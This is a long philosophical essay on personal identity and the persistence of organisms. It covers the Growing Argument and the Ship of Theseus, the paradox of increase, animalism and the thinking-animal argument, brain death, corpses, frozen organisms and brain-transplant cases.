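Bowin (2002), in *Chrysippus' Puzzle about Identity*, accepts most of this but thinks that the sceptics could have escaped the argument. They held that the old individual perishes when a new one comes into being, so they had no reason to agree that Theon is alive inside Dion. They also regarded peculiarly qualified individuals as a Stoic fantasy, and would hardly have accepted a principle about them. Bowin repairs both steps. Suppose that Theon, a man with one foot, miraculously grows another, and call the result Dion.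 All of Theon's matter is still there, just as eight pebbles are still there after someone adds a ninth. If matter alone determines identity, Theon is still there too. It also follows that one portion of matter cannot be two people, so the sceptics have to accept that principle whatever they think of Stoic qualities.

Bowin's version is harder to rebut, but it relies on a first stage that Philo does not mention. On either version, Chrysippus has a good case against the claim that matter alone determines identity, but he still needs to explain how Theon could die from an operation that removed no part of him.

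### When every part has gone

Plutarch also reports that the Athenians preserved the ship in which Theseus had sailed home, replacing its timbers as they decayed. Philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. Sedley points out that the ship raises a different problem from the Growing Argument. Nobody would have worried about the ship after a few repairs, and it became famous only when hardly any of the old wood was left, whereas the sceptics meant the Growing Argument to apply to even the smallest change of matter.

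In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes made the case harder by supposing that someone had kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order, making a second ship. The repaired ship has continuity of form, since a ship of that design was in use at every stage and no single repair changed much. The reassembled ship has the original matter. They cannot both be the ship of Theseus, because they would then be the same ship. Routine maintenance does not usually force this choice, because people rarely build a second ship from the discarded parts.

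In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (2020), Rose, Machery and colleagues presented a version of the puzzle to 2,722 people in 22 countries. In the story, John builds a rowboat called Drifter and replaces every plank over thirty years. He then builds a second boat from the old planks, using the old plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, who disagree about which boat that is. The researchers excluded 296 people who had misunderstood the story. Of the rest, 64 per cent said that Drifter was the repaired boat. In Italy 82 per cent said so, while people in Mongolia split evenly. Among the indigenous Nasa people of Colombia, 71 per cent chose the boat made of the old planks. People on both sides were, on average, about 79 per cent certain.

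Rose and colleagues concluded that the case is a genuine puzzle. Marta Campdelacreu and her colleagues objected in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) that the tests provide no evidence on whether it is, since people may disagree with one another without any of them feeling torn. *Two Ships of Theseus* addressed the objection with five further studies, which also allowed people to favour both boats. Between 44 and 71 per cent did so, and in every study this was the most common answer. Many people do seem to feel the pull of form and matter at once. Their answers can't settle which boat is Drifter, and Rose and colleagues did not claim that they could.

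A living body is more like the repaired boat. Suppose someone collected the atoms a woman had shed and assembled them into a body like the one she had at twenty. It would be strange to conclude that the woman who had been alive all along was the impostor. Keeping the same matter seems less important to the identity of an organism than to that of a boat.

In an old Buddhist story, two demons replace every part of a man's body in one night. The story comes from the *Dà zhìdù lùn*, a treatise that survives in a Chinese translation from the early fifth century. *Is This Me?*, by Huang and Ganeri, provides an English version. A traveller is spending the night in an empty house when a demon brings in a corpse. A second demon arrives and claims the corpse as his own, and they ask the traveller who carried it in. He expects to die whatever he says, so he tells the truth and names the first demon.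 The second demon tears off his arm, and the first replaces it with an arm from the corpse. They replace his other arm, his feet, his head and the rest of him in the same way, then eat his original body and leave. The traveller cannot decide whether he still has a body, because the one he has belongs to someone else. When he asks some monks, they tell him that he has discovered for himself that there is no "I", and that there never was one.

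Huang and Ganeri point out that the monks' conclusion does not follow. The traveller remembers the body his mother gave birth to and can find his way home, so one could say that he has survived in a different body. Some Buddhists held that a person persists by psychological continuity, and they could have said this. The conclusion would follow only if a lasting self had to be the original body or something else that the demons had destroyed.

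Huang and Ganeri find a subtler argument in the story as a whole. It makes no sense for the traveller to say that he is the same as before, or to say that he has ceased to exist, since he is there to say it. Philosophers of the Madhyamaka school, to which the treatise belongs, took a question with no acceptable answer as proof that the concept behind it was empty. That conclusion does not follow, because people can be unable to decide which boat is Drifter without doubting that there are rowboats. A Madhyamaka philosopher would reply that the concept of a rowboat is empty too, but that is a thesis about all concepts, and the story of the demons gives it no further support.

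### The paradox of increase

Olson (2006), in *The Paradox of Increase*, restates the Growing Argument without the comparison to numbers. One of the paper's examples is a house of red Lego bricks that someone extends with blue ones. Let "the red block" be the thing made up of just the red bricks. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the house gains the blue bricks as parts.
2. After the building work, the house is made up of the blue bricks and the red block.
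3. The red block does not gain the blue bricks.
4. The red block existed before the work began.
5. At that time the house and the red block had all the same bricks, in the same arrangement.
6. Two different things cannot be made of exactly the same parts at the same time.
7. So the house was the red block.
8. So the house does not gain the blue bricks, which contradicts the supposition.

The same steps apply to a woman who takes in one atom from her breakfast, with "all of her except that atom" in place of the red block. A similar argument rules out losing a part. If both arguments are sound, nothing can have different parts at different times. Olson calls this mereological constancy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes.

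If the argument were sound, nobody would be human for long enough to keep a promise, contrary to ordinary beliefs about people. The being you now call your mother would last only until her body next gained or lost an atom, when another being would replace her. Olson puts the rate of replacement at trillions a second. Alternatively, if the atoms she sheds remain parts of her, she would be a cloud of matter, billions of years old, that has a human shape only for a moment.

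### Which step to give up

Olson finds no cheap way out. Each escape requires giving up something that most people would accept without a second thought.

Constitution theorists reject step 6. Suppose a sculptor makes a statue from a lump of clay and later squashes it. The clay is still there but the statue is not, so, they argue, there must have been two things made of the same matter but able to survive different changes. The clay constituted the statue without being identical to it. Likewise, the house and the red block were two things all along, and only the house could grow. David Wiggins, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Lynne Rudder Baker have defended views of this kind. On this approach, a person is made of one collection of atoms today and a different one tomorrow.

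Believers in constitution still have to explain why only the house could grow, since the house and the block had the same bricks in the same arrangement before the work began. They can't just answer that one is a house and the other a mere block if the only thing that makes it a house is that it can gain and lose bricks. Olson thinks they will have to treat the difference as a basic fact with no explanation. The difficulty is worse with people, because the mass of matter sitting in a woman's chair has a working brain, and they would have to explain why it isn't thinking her thoughts.

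The theory of temporal parts removes this mystery. On this theory, things extend through time as well as space, and a person has a childhood in the way that a football match has a first half. The house and the red block share their early stages, including the bricks, but have different later stages. This later difference is enough to distinguish them, so there is no need for a hidden difference at the start. A person, on this theory, is a whole life, and an atom that she took in at forty belongs only to its later stages.

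This theory has odd consequences of its own. For every stretch of your life, there is a thing that exists for just that long. One of them began last midnight and will end tonight, but it presumably expects to see tomorrow, on the same evidence that you have. The theory also seems to imply that nothing could have had parts other than those it actually has. In that case, if you had eaten a few atoms fewer this morning, someone else would have been living your life. Some defenders reply that "you could have eaten less" is true if someone sufficiently like you eats less in another possible situation, but that reply is controversial.

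Another option is to deny step 2 because there is no red block after the work, only a lot of red bricks. Peter van Inwagen holds that atoms compose something only when they make up a living organism. On his view, a woman exists and can grow, but there is no object made up of all of her except one atom. Strictly speaking, there is no such object as her head either, only atoms arranged in the shape of a head. Olson favours a solution of this kind.

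Some philosophers go further and hold that no concrete object has parts, a view Schaffer calls mereological nihilism in *From Nihilism to Monism*. According to *Material objects* (University of Notre Dame, 2009), a philosopher can deny that there are statues and lumps of clay without denying that there are material things, since the puzzle about statues and clay depends on their having parts. Schaffer argues that a nihilist should believe in only one object, the whole world. Nihilists avoid the puzzle about growing people, but they must then say that there are no people, unless a person is a thing without parts. Since a thing without parts cannot grow by gaining one, they have accepted the paradox's conclusion.

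Someone who denies step 4 says that the red block came into existence when the blue bricks arrived, which is an odd way to make a red object. Chrysippus's verdict on Theon is the same idea in reverse, since Theon ceases to exist when a surgeon removes something that was never part of him. *The paradox of decrease and dependent parts* defends that verdict on the Aristotelian ground that some parts of a thing depend on the whole for their existence, which is more plausible for a body than for a pile of Lego. If some parts do depend on the whole, a change to the whole might destroy such a part without altering anything inside it.

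A few philosophers accept step 7 but say that the house and the block were one thing before the work and are two things after it. They then have to explain how, if the house was the block, the house could be about to grow on the day before the work when the block was not. Prica (2025), in *Resisting the Paradox of Increase*, appeals instead to essence, treating it as a basic notion that helps explain how a thing can change its parts and remain the same thing.

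Roderick Chisholm accepted the conclusion for ordinary objects. He held that, strictly speaking, nothing changes its parts, and that what we call one table for convenience is a succession of different things. Olson compares this to the remark that the Prime Minister was a woman in 1980 and is now a man, which nobody takes to be about a single human being. Some philosophers interpret what we say about people in the same way. On their view, "Judy taught in 1980 and is now retired" means only that the retired woman is psychologically continuous with a teacher of 1980. Chisholm did not want to treat people like tables, and he once defended the idea that each of us is a tiny physical particle. On that theory, the details of turnover would matter a great deal, since the particle would have to be one that the body keeps.

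The modest argument survives most of this. Constitution theorists say that I am made of my atoms but not identical to them. On the theory of temporal parts, the collection of atoms and I share only a brief stage. Van Inwagen would say that my atoms compose me, and that there is no further object, the collection, that I could be identical to. To resist the conclusion, one must hold that identity can be temporary or deny, as the sceptics do, that I existed yesterday.

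### From changing matter to a soul

Chisholm's problem suggests an argument for the soul. If nothing can survive a change of parts, and I have existed for years while my body changed its parts, then I am not my body or any other composite thing. Perhaps I am something immaterial that has no parts.

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, argued in *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) that we have already lost a great part of our bodies, perhaps all of them, and remained the same living agents, so we have no reason to suppose that losing our bodies at death will destroy us. He also distinguished a strict sense of "same", which applies to persons, from the loose sense in which a tree is the same after fifty years. Half a century later, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that a person is indivisible. He said that a man who loses an arm is no less of a person, and joked that if the arm had been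 part of the person, it would be entitled to part of his estate.

Neither argument shows that there is a soul. Locke's oak also outlives its original matter, but it doesn't survive being felled and burned, because what continued through the changes was a living tree. Similarly, a person keeps a working body while its matter is gradually replaced, but not after death. Reid's joke shows that a severed arm is not part of anyone, but the arm may still have been part of a person before it was severed.

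Olson prefers the argument from mereological constancy to any of the traditional arguments against materialism, but sees a gap in it. Even if nothing can change its parts, there is a material being in your chair at this instant, with a working brain. If it is thinking your thoughts, there is no reason to suppose that an immaterial being is thinking them too. A defender of the soul can reply that a being that lasts only a billionth of a second could not think. Others answer that a momentary being might count as thinking because of what came just before it, as a blob of paint can represent a window because of the blobs around it. Olson thinks no one knows whether a momentary being could think.

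Richard Swinburne, the best-known recent defender of the soul, argues for it without relying on changing matter. He says that I could conceivably go on existing after my whole body is destroyed. Since he holds that nothing can survive if every part of it has gone, he concludes that I must already have a part that is not bodily. The usual objection is that we can conceive of things that are not possible. People could once imagine water without hydrogen because they did not know what water was. If I am an organism, surviving my body's destruction may be impossible in the same way.

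Immanuel Kant raised a more awkward problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). When an elastic ball strikes another like it head-on, it stops and the second ball moves off with all its motion. Kant imagined mental states passing in the same way from one immaterial substance to the next. The last substance would seem to remember everything that had happened to the earlier ones, and it would feel just as if one self had lasted throughout. So our awareness of having lasted does not prove that a single soul has been present all along. If a soul could be replaced without anyone noticing, as atoms are, people who believe in souls need to explain why keeping the same soul should matter more than keeping the same atoms.

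### Persistence without a criterion

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for something that persistence consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Trenton Merricks as the clearest advocate of anticriterialism, the view that persistence has no informative criterion. Merricks doesn't need souls to hold this view, and takes human beings to be material organisms. On this view, bodily and mental continuity are evidence that someone has survived, as wet streets are evidence of rain, but they need not guarantee survival or be what it consists in.

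The comparison also suggests a reply. We know that wet streets go with rain because we can see the rain. Nobody has observed a person's persistence apart from the continuity of a body and a mind. If persistence were something more than this continuity, it is hard to see how anyone could have learned that the continuity was evidence for it. Merricks might answer that each of us remembers having been here yesterday, but the last substance in Kant's series would seem to remember that too.

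## The self as a living organism

Locke applied his account of the oak to human animals too, but he did not think it told us how long a person lasts, because he believed that a person could pass from one human animal to another. Animalists deny this because they hold that each of us is a human animal. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, lists Plato, Descartes, Hume and Kant among those who rejected animalism and finds hardly any major supporters except Aristotle and his followers. He estimates that nine out of ten philosophers writing about personal identity deny that we are animals or say things that rule it out.

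### Body, organism and life

"I am my body", "I am an animal" and "I last as long as my life does" are different claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting another. They are easy to confuse, especially for people who don't believe in souls.

The bodily criterion says that a person lasts exactly as long as her body does. It seems to imply that a woman who dies quietly still exists in the mortuary, because her body is there. People also speak of bodies with metal legs, and science fiction describes entirely robotic bodies, so a body might outlast the organism. These claims depend on what counts as someone's body, and animalists doubt that anyone has explained this. Van Inwagen avoids the word "body" in *When Are Objects Parts?* because he thinks neither ordinary speech nor any definition has given it a clear meaning in this debate.

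Animalism says that each of us is numerically identical to a human organism. It doesn't define "person", so gods or intelligent robots could be persons without being animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), most animalists think that being a person is like being a teenager, a phase that an animal enters and may later leave. Olson compares persons to locomotors, things that can move under their own power. Slugs and missiles are both locomotors, but we can't infer from this how long either will last.

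If we are animals, we last as long as those animals do. Most animalists give a biological account of how long that is, but animalism alone doesn't imply one. Rory Madden, for example, argues in *Human Persistence* (2016) that an animalist can accept the common intuitions about moving someone's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, to another head. Philosophers have usually assumed that animalists must reject these intuitions.

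The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exact statement of the biological criterion that Olson and van Inwagen favour. Let *x* be a human animal that exists at one time, and let *y* be something that exists at a later time. Then:

*y* is *x* if and only if *y* continues the life processes that *x* was undergoing.

These processes are what Olson calls purely animal functions, such as metabolism, breathing and blood circulation, and they do not include thinking. They stop at death, so nobody survives it, and what is left is strictly speaking an animal's remains rather than a dead animal.

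Other animalists, including Michael Ayers and David Mackie, believe that an animal can continue to exist after it dies. On their version, *y* is *x* if and only if *y* keeps enough of the structure that made *x* capable of living. An animal that dies peacefully therefore continues to exist as a corpse until decay destroys that structure. The Encyclopedia calls this view somatic animalism, and calls the view based on life processes organic animalism.

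### How a life keeps hold of changing matter

A marble statue keeps its shape because marble is stable, but the materials of a living body decay unless the body constantly repairs and replaces them. An organism must therefore keep exchanging matter to survive. Olson (2004), in *Animalism and the Corpse Problem*, compares an organism to a fountain, which keeps its shape only while water flows through it. The body breaks food down into small molecules, builds some of them into new proteins and membranes, and expels what it can't use. Cells need oxygen from the blood to do this. If the supply fails, the repairs stop, and the structures that carried them out soon begin to decay too.

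Van Inwagen calls this activity a life. Atkinson (2016), in *A Reply to Anders' 'Mind, Mortality and Material Being'*, sets out the theory. A life is a particular event, as a particular storm is, and it meets three conditions:

- It is self-maintaining, so it keeps itself going by its own processes. The jet of a fountain does not, because it needs a pump.
- It is well individuated, which means that it is reasonably clear whether a life observed at one time is the same life as one observed at another.
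- It is "jealous". The activity of the same particles cannot constitute two lives at once.

The third condition allows a living woman to have parts that are also alive, such as her cells. The particles in one cell are only a few of those whose activity makes up her life, so the cell's life and hers don't have exactly the same particles.

On this theory, particles compose an organism when their activity constitutes a life. Van Inwagen's principle of persistence then says:

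Suppose the activity of the *x*s constitutes a life at one time, and the activity of the *y*s constitutes a life at another. Then the *x*s and the *y*s compose the same organism if and only if those lives are the same.

Under the biological criterion, an organism can survive even if none of its original particles remain. The replacement of the body's matter is therefore no objection to the criterion, because on this view taking in and expelling particles is part of what a life does.

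How the replacement happens does matter. *Can Life Be a Criterion of Persistence Through Time?* (Conni, 2004) explains that van Inwagen thinks of an organism as a thing whose own nature determines how it changes its parts. A table changes its parts only when something outside acts on it. The same was true of the rowboat Drifter, and this difference from organisms may be why the puzzle about the two boats seems less troubling when it is about bodies.

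The principle explains the sameness of an organism by the sameness of its life, but it doesn't explain what makes a later life the same life. Van Inwagen relies on our usually being able to tell. It isn't enough that each stage of a life brings about the next. When an amoeba divides, its activity brings about the activity of both new amoebas, and the parent cannot be identical to both. The biological criterion stated above has the same gap, since both new amoebas seem to continue the parent's life processes.

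Skrzypek (2024) argues that animalists face a dilemma about whether the continuity of a life reduces to more basic facts. If they say it doesn't, their view is close to hylomorphism, Aristotle's theory that a living thing consists of matter and a form, or soul. If they try to reduce it, Skrzypek thinks Thomas Aquinas's version of hylomorphism has the advantage, because it avoids two serious worries about animalism.

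Van Inwagen treats a life as an event and the organism as the thing that has it. John Dupré, Daniel Nicholson and Anne Sophie Meincke go further and say that an organism is a process, more like a whirlpool than a stone. On their view, an organism looks like a lasting thing but is a pattern that constant activity maintains for a time. Nicholson contrasts organisms with machines. A tractor can sit switched off in a shed for a year and keep the same parts, but most animals would die long before then. Dupré also points to life cycles, in which a caterpillar and a butterfly are stages of one development, and to the microbes that many organisms depend on.

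Meincke applies the idea to people. A process consists of changes, so if a person is a process, it is not surprising that she continues through them. If we think of her as a thing instead, it seems puzzling that she could remain the same while everything about her changes.

Metabolism fits this view and van Inwagen's equally well, because a thing that depends on a process would exchange its matter in the same way. Calling an organism a process does not settle when one organism has ended and another has begun, because processes such as storms can merge and split, as amoebas can. Process philosophers must also say whether a process is wholly present at each moment, as we usually take a person to be. If it is spread out in time, their view is close to the theory of temporal parts.

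### The thinking-animal argument

None of this shows that we are organisms. The standard argument that we are, which Olson developed from earlier versions by Paul Snowdon, William Carter and Ayers, has three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. So you are that animal.

The argument is valid, so anyone who denies that we are animals has to reject at least one of its premises. Olson compares it to reasoning about a burglary. If a man entered the vault, any man who entered it stole the money, and only Snodgrass both entered it and stole the money, then Snodgrass is a man.

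#### Are there any human animals?

Denying premise 1 in effect means denying that there are any organisms. Idealists deny this because they think there are no material things. Chisholm's view that nothing can change its parts also implies that there are no organisms, since organisms would have to change their parts all the time.

Olson answers that denying the existence of human animals rarely helps his opponents. Two of the main views held by opponents of animalism are that we are constituted by human animals and that we are temporal parts of them, and both views require human animals to exist. The denial would help someone who believes that we are souls, but such a person usually believes in animals too.

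#### Can animals think?

Sydney Shoemaker offers the best-known reason for rejecting premise 2. On his theory, a state is a pain because of what typically causes it and what it causes. Damage to the body brings it on, and it makes the being that has it cry out or pull away. Shoemaker holds that a mental state's effects must occur in the being that has the state.

Suppose a surgeon moves your cerebrum into another head. Your beliefs and intentions would have their usual effects in the recipient, so by Shoemaker's rule the recipient would be you. It follows that psychological continuity is enough for any thinking being to persist. But it isn't enough for an organism, because the surgeon has moved only an organ and left the animal behind. Shoemaker concludes that organisms cannot think.

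Animalists find this impossible to believe. The human animal in your chair has a healthy brain and a long education, and if it can't think, no organism can. Dogs would then have no more feeling than trees. Shoemaker's later work distinguishes animals from organisms, which lets him soften this by saying that the dog feels pain but the organism does not. But there would still be an organism in the same place as the dog, with the dog's whole nervous system, that feels nothing.

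The rule about effects is also open to doubt. In everyday life, a person's intentions guide that same person's later actions. But nobody has ever transplanted a cerebrum, and an animalist can say that if yours were transplanted, your intentions would guide someone else's actions.

#### How many thinkers are in the chair?

Denying premise 3 means accepting that you share your chair with another thinker, the animal. Defenders of this view reply that in everyday life we count two beings this closely related as one. Olson can therefore say that he is the only author of his essay and that his wife has only one husband.

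Olson thinks there is a worse problem than overcrowding. If the animal thinks your thoughts, it has the same reasons you have for believing that it isn't an animal, and it is wrong. He asks how you could know that you aren't the one making the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a machine that makes a perfect copy of whoever steps into it. Two people wake up in identical boxes with the same apparent memories, and neither can tell whether she is the original.

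In his solution, Harold Noonan accepts that the animal thinks, but says that only beings that persist by psychological continuity are persons, and that "I" refers only to persons. When the animal says "I am a person", it is talking about you, and what it says is true. You can therefore know that you are a person and not the animal, because you are whatever "I" refers to when you say it.

Animalists object that, on Noonan's view, there would be a rational, self-conscious being in your chair that was not a person. If a being could have all your mental and moral capacities and still not be a person, it would be hard to see why being a person mattered. The question also arises without the word "I", because we can ask what is thinking this thought, and on Noonan's view the animal is one correct answer.

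In *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, Brueckner and Buford argue that Olson's claim about knowledge is implausible. If they are right, you could know that you were not an animal that had the same thoughts as you, but there would still be two thinkers in the same place.

Baker, who holds that animals constitute persons, finds premise 3 ambiguous. She distinguishes properties a thing has in its own right from those it has only because of what it constitutes or what constitutes it. For example, a marble statue of an ogre is three metres tall only because it is constituted by a piece of marble that is three metres tall in its own right. The marble is ugly only because it constitutes the statue, which is ugly in its own right.

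On Baker's view, the animal feels pain in its own right, and the person borrows the pain from it. But the ability to think of oneself as oneself belongs to the person, and the animal only borrows it. You are the being that has this ability in its own right, so you are not the animal.

Baker can also say that you "are" an animal, meaning that an animal constitutes you. Olson calls this salesman's hype, because you would still be something other than the animal. His more serious challenge is to explain the difference between you and the animal. A block of marble becomes ugly in the way an ogre is only when someone carves it into a statue of one, so it is easy to see why its ugliness depends on the statue. But a human animal's brain develops until it can support thoughts about itself, so it is much less clear why the animal should need to borrow those thoughts from something else.

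#### Too many candidates

The argument may prove too much, because we can replace "human animal" with "human head". There is a head where you are, it has a working brain, and you are the only thinker there, so you are a head. The same reasoning works for everything from the waist up, or for all of you except your right leg. You can't be all of these things, so animalists need a reason to choose the whole animal.

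On van Inwagen's view, heads do not exist, so a person could not be a head instead of an animal. Olson acknowledges that this argument will persuade only people who already accept van Inwagen's theory.

Van Inwagen also uses the turnover of matter against one large group of rivals, the mere masses of atoms. Some philosophers hold that any atoms at all compose an object, however scattered they are, and that the object is the same one for as long as the atoms exist. The argument against them is as follows:

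1. Suppose that this theory is true. The atoms that composed me ten years ago then composed exactly one object, so I was that object.
2. A thing cannot later come apart from itself, so I am still that object.
3. Those atoms have since spread around the world. The object they compose now is a thin shell about eight thousand miles across.
4. I am not a shell eight thousand miles across, so the theory is false.

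In a note, van Inwagen admits that some of the atoms never left, including most of those in the cholesterol around his nerve fibres. This doesn't affect the argument, which needs only that the atoms that composed him ten years ago do not compose him now. A constitution theorist would object to the first step, since on that view the atoms composed two objects at once. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some atoms compose nothing. The atoms in a head might still compose a head, or those in a brain might compose a brain.

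It is also odd that the main argument for animalism is about thinking, since animalists say we could exist without it. Stephan Blatti argues instead from ancestry. If we are not animals, neither are our parents or any earlier ancestors, which seems to contradict the theory of evolution. A constitution theorist can reply that the organisms that constitute us evolved from earlier organisms, and that biology requires no more.

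### Embryos and the vegetative state

People who look at an ultrasound picture of a 12-week-old foetus usually think they are seeing someone who will later be born, learn to talk and go to school. Animalists agree. But if survival always requires psychological continuity, this is false, because the foetus has no beliefs or memories for anyone to inherit. The foetus would then either cease to exist when it begins to think, which Olson finds absurd, or grow into an adult animal with the same brain as the person, in which case the problem of the two thinkers arises again.

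It is harder to say when the animal begins. A fertilised egg soon divides into two cells, and van Inwagen thinks it then ceases to exist, as an amoeba does when it divides. For about two weeks, the embryo may still split into twins. Olson and some other animalists therefore think that the human organism begins only when the cells start to work together as a unit. On this view, a woman was once a foetus but never a fertilised egg.

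A patient in a permanent vegetative state can breathe and digest food but has lost all mental capacities for good. Both groups of animalists say that she still exists, even if she is no longer a person by Locke's definition. According to Olson, most families believe this too. They may decide that her life has lost its value, but they don't usually think that the living body in the bed is numerically different from her. Their attitude is some evidence for animalism because it concerns a real situation, not an imaginary one. The evidence is weak, though, because people also treat a corpse as the person who died, for example when they kiss it goodbye.

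### Bodies maintained after brain death

In most countries, doctors may declare a patient dead when the whole brain or the brainstem has permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator still moves air through the lungs and the heart still beats. A common justification was that without a working brain, the body is no longer an integrated organism and will soon collapse.

In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this justification. He found about 175 reported cases in which the body had kept functioning for at least a week after brain death, 56 of them reported in enough detail to analyse. Of these 56 bodies, half lasted more than a month, nearly a third more than two months, and four more than a year. The longest case was a boy who had lost all brain function to meningitis at age four. His body had lasted over 14 years by 1998 and went on to last about 20. The autopsy found no recognisable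 brain tissue. Bodies in this condition have healed wounds, fought infections, grown and gone through puberty, and pregnant women have carried foetuses for weeks or months.

These cases can't show how long such bodies usually last, because doctors normally withdraw support soon after the diagnosis. Critics also doubted that doctors had tested thoroughly for brain death in every case. But one sound case is enough to show that a body can keep many of its functions working together without a brain.

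Olson and van Inwagen have both treated the brainstem as the organ that directs an organism's life. In *Animals, Identity and Persistence*, Belshaw argues that a working brainstem is neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal's life to continue. The objection that a body on a ventilator does not maintain itself would also apply to a patient whose spinal injury has paralysed her breathing, and nobody doubts that she is alive if she is awake and talking.

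In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, McMahan (1995) calls the whole-brain definition of death an unstable compromise between two ideas. One is that a person ceases to exist when she permanently loses the capacity for consciousness, and the other is that an organism dies when it stops functioning as an integrated whole. McMahan thinks both are right, because the person and the organism are different things. On this view, the boy with meningitis could have ceased to exist at four although his organism lived on.

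Organic animalists cannot separate the boy's survival from the organism's. They must say either that he lived for 20 years without a working brain, or that he ceased to exist at the age of four and what kept growing was not the same organism. Shewmon's evidence favours the first answer, but many people would find that answer hard to believe.

### Corpses

Baker and Shoemaker have turned the thinking-animal argument against animalists. When you die, you will probably leave a corpse. Dying doesn't seem to create a new material object, so the corpse must already exist as your living body. That body has your brain, so it should think your thoughts. If animals cease to exist at death, the body is not an animal, and you can't know that you are the animal rather than the body.

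Olson offers two ways to avoid the extra thinker. If somatic animalists are right, the animal will one day be the corpse, so the animal and the body are the same thing and there is only one thinker. Suppose instead that a living organism and a corpse are such different things that no animal could become a corpse. Then no living body could become one either. This means that death creates a new object, the corpse, which is odd, but there is again only one thinker before death.

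Olson suspects that animals cease to exist when they die, partly because it is hard to say what would keep a dead animal in existence. Ayers and Mackie suggest that an organism persists as long as its particles are arranged as they are largely because of what its life did when it was last going on. But if a fire destroyed all of a dead man's body except one finger, this would imply that he now exists as a finger, since the finger's particles are arranged as they are because of his life.

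A somatic animalist could require that most of the particles remain, but living animals can survive losing most of their matter. They could instead require that the remains still be an organism, but they would then have to explain why a whole corpse is an organism and a finger is not, without appealing to a life, since neither has one. Olson claims that nobody has yet done this, not that it is impossible.

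### Frozen and dried animals

In *What it is to die*, Gilmore discusses cryptobiosis, a state in which an organism's metabolism is hardly measurable or has reversibly stopped. Tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals, enter it when they dry out and recover when they are wet again. Human embryos enter it when clinics freeze them.

Taken literally, the biological criterion implies that a dried tardigrade has ceased to exist, because its life processes have stopped. Somatic animalists avoid this result because they hold that an organism persists as long as its bodily structure does, and the tardigrade's structure is still intact. Organic animalists usually change the criterion so that an organism ceases to exist only when its life has stopped and cannot be restarted.

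It is unclear what "cannot" means here. If it depended on medical skill, a man whose heart stopped in 1850 might have ceased to exist within minutes, while a man in the same physical condition today would still exist because a hospital could revive him. Van Inwagen has a better test, as Atkinson explains. A life that has stopped is suspended, and can begin again, if the particles have kept their properties and their relations to one another. If the particles have separated, the life is disrupted and cannot begin again. Cooling a cat almost to absolute zero without damaging it would suspend its life, while fifteen minutes of decay at room temperature would disrupt it.

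Van Inwagen is inclined to say that a frozen cat still exists, but adds that his theory doesn't depend on this. The claim is difficult for him because he holds that particles compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, and the particles in a frozen cat are almost inactive. But if he denied that the cat still exists, he would have to say that it ceased to exist when it froze and came back when someone thawed it.

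Many living people developed from embryos that were frozen, usually within a week of fertilisation. If Olson is right that a human organism begins only after about two weeks, these people were never frozen themselves.

### Inorganic parts

Suppose that surgeons replace a man's organs one at a time with devices of metal and plastic. Olson holds that no animal can have inorganic parts, so if the man's leg is replaced with a metal one, the animal becomes smaller and has something attached to it. It shrinks further with each replacement. It can survive the loss of its heart if a pump does the same work, just as a patient can survive on other kinds of life support. But once the last living tissue has gone, the animal no longer exists, even if the machine walks, talks and remembers the man's childhood. Someone who accepts the bodily criterion could say that the man has survived with a robotic body.

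Mackie's version of somatic animalism seems to lead to the same conclusion as Olson's. On his view, an animal must keep a structure that its natural biological development produced, but surgeons produced the machine's structure.

Animalists need to explain why a metal hip is not part of the animal. They could say that something is part of an animal if and only if the animal's life either produced it or now maintains it. This condition excludes the hip but includes tooth enamel, which the animal's life produced, and a transplanted kidney, which it maintains. Requiring parts to be alive would exclude enamel, which also doesn't exchange its matter, and requiring the animal's own life to have produced them would exclude the kidney. A device that rebuilt itself from materials in the blood, as a kidney does, would meet the condition too, and a man who received enough of these devices might remain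 an animal after he had lost every cell he was born with.

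## The self as a brain

Someone who receives another person's kidney is the same patient with a new kidney. But most people expect that after a brain transplant, the person who wakes up would be the one the brain came from. If they are right, this counts against animalism.

In the best-known case, which Sydney Shoemaker published in 1963, surgeons remove the brains of two men, Brown and Robinson, and mistakenly put Brown's brain into Robinson's head. That patient, whom Shoemaker calls Brownson, survives, and the other dies. Brownson is shocked by his appearance, and when he sees Brown's body he exclaims that it is him lying there. He gives his name as Brown, recognises Brown's wife, whom Robinson had never met, and describes events in Brown's life as his own.

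The case leads to a short argument against animalism:

1. Brown goes with his brain, so Brownson is Brown.
2. No organism goes with its brain. The surgeons have moved an organ, and the organism it came from stays behind with an empty head.
3. So Brown is not an organism.

The conclusion applies even to people who never have the operation. If you would go with your brain and no organism would go with its brain, you already differ from every organism, so by Leibniz's Law you are not an organism.

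Many philosophers now imagine a transplant in which surgeons move only the cerebrum. The brainstem keeps the donor's body breathing, so it is clearer that an organism stays behind. Van Inwagen thinks a whole brain, if kept alive, could itself be an organism, because it would still have the parts that coordinate a body's life.

### Is Brownson really Brown?

Most animalists reject the first premise and say that Brownson is Robinson with a new brain. Olson (2016), in *The Remnant-Person Problem*, admits that this sounds odd. On this view, the operation has erased Robinson's memories and plans and given him many false beliefs, including about where he lives, what his job is and who his mother is.

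Paul Snowdon tried to make the animalist description of a cerebrum transplant easier to accept by telling it from the recipient's side. In his version, you have an inoperable tumour in your cerebrum, and doctors can give you a healthy cerebrum from a donor. They can't erase the donor's memories without ruining the organ, so you will wake up with the wrong memories. Your family will teach you your real name and history and reintroduce you to your favourite food and music. Described this way, the operation sounds like a treatment you would survive.

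Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, doubts that this impression lasts. The lessons look sinister if the patient protests that this is not his name and these people are not his family, and the doctors advise keeping him away from the telephone in case he asks strangers to rescue him. Snowdon's story also depends on there being a recipient, and there would be none if surgeons kept the cerebrum alive in a vat and destroyed the rest of the animal. Snowdon shows that people's reactions depend partly on how the story is told, but his version works best for someone who forgets where the new cerebrum came from.

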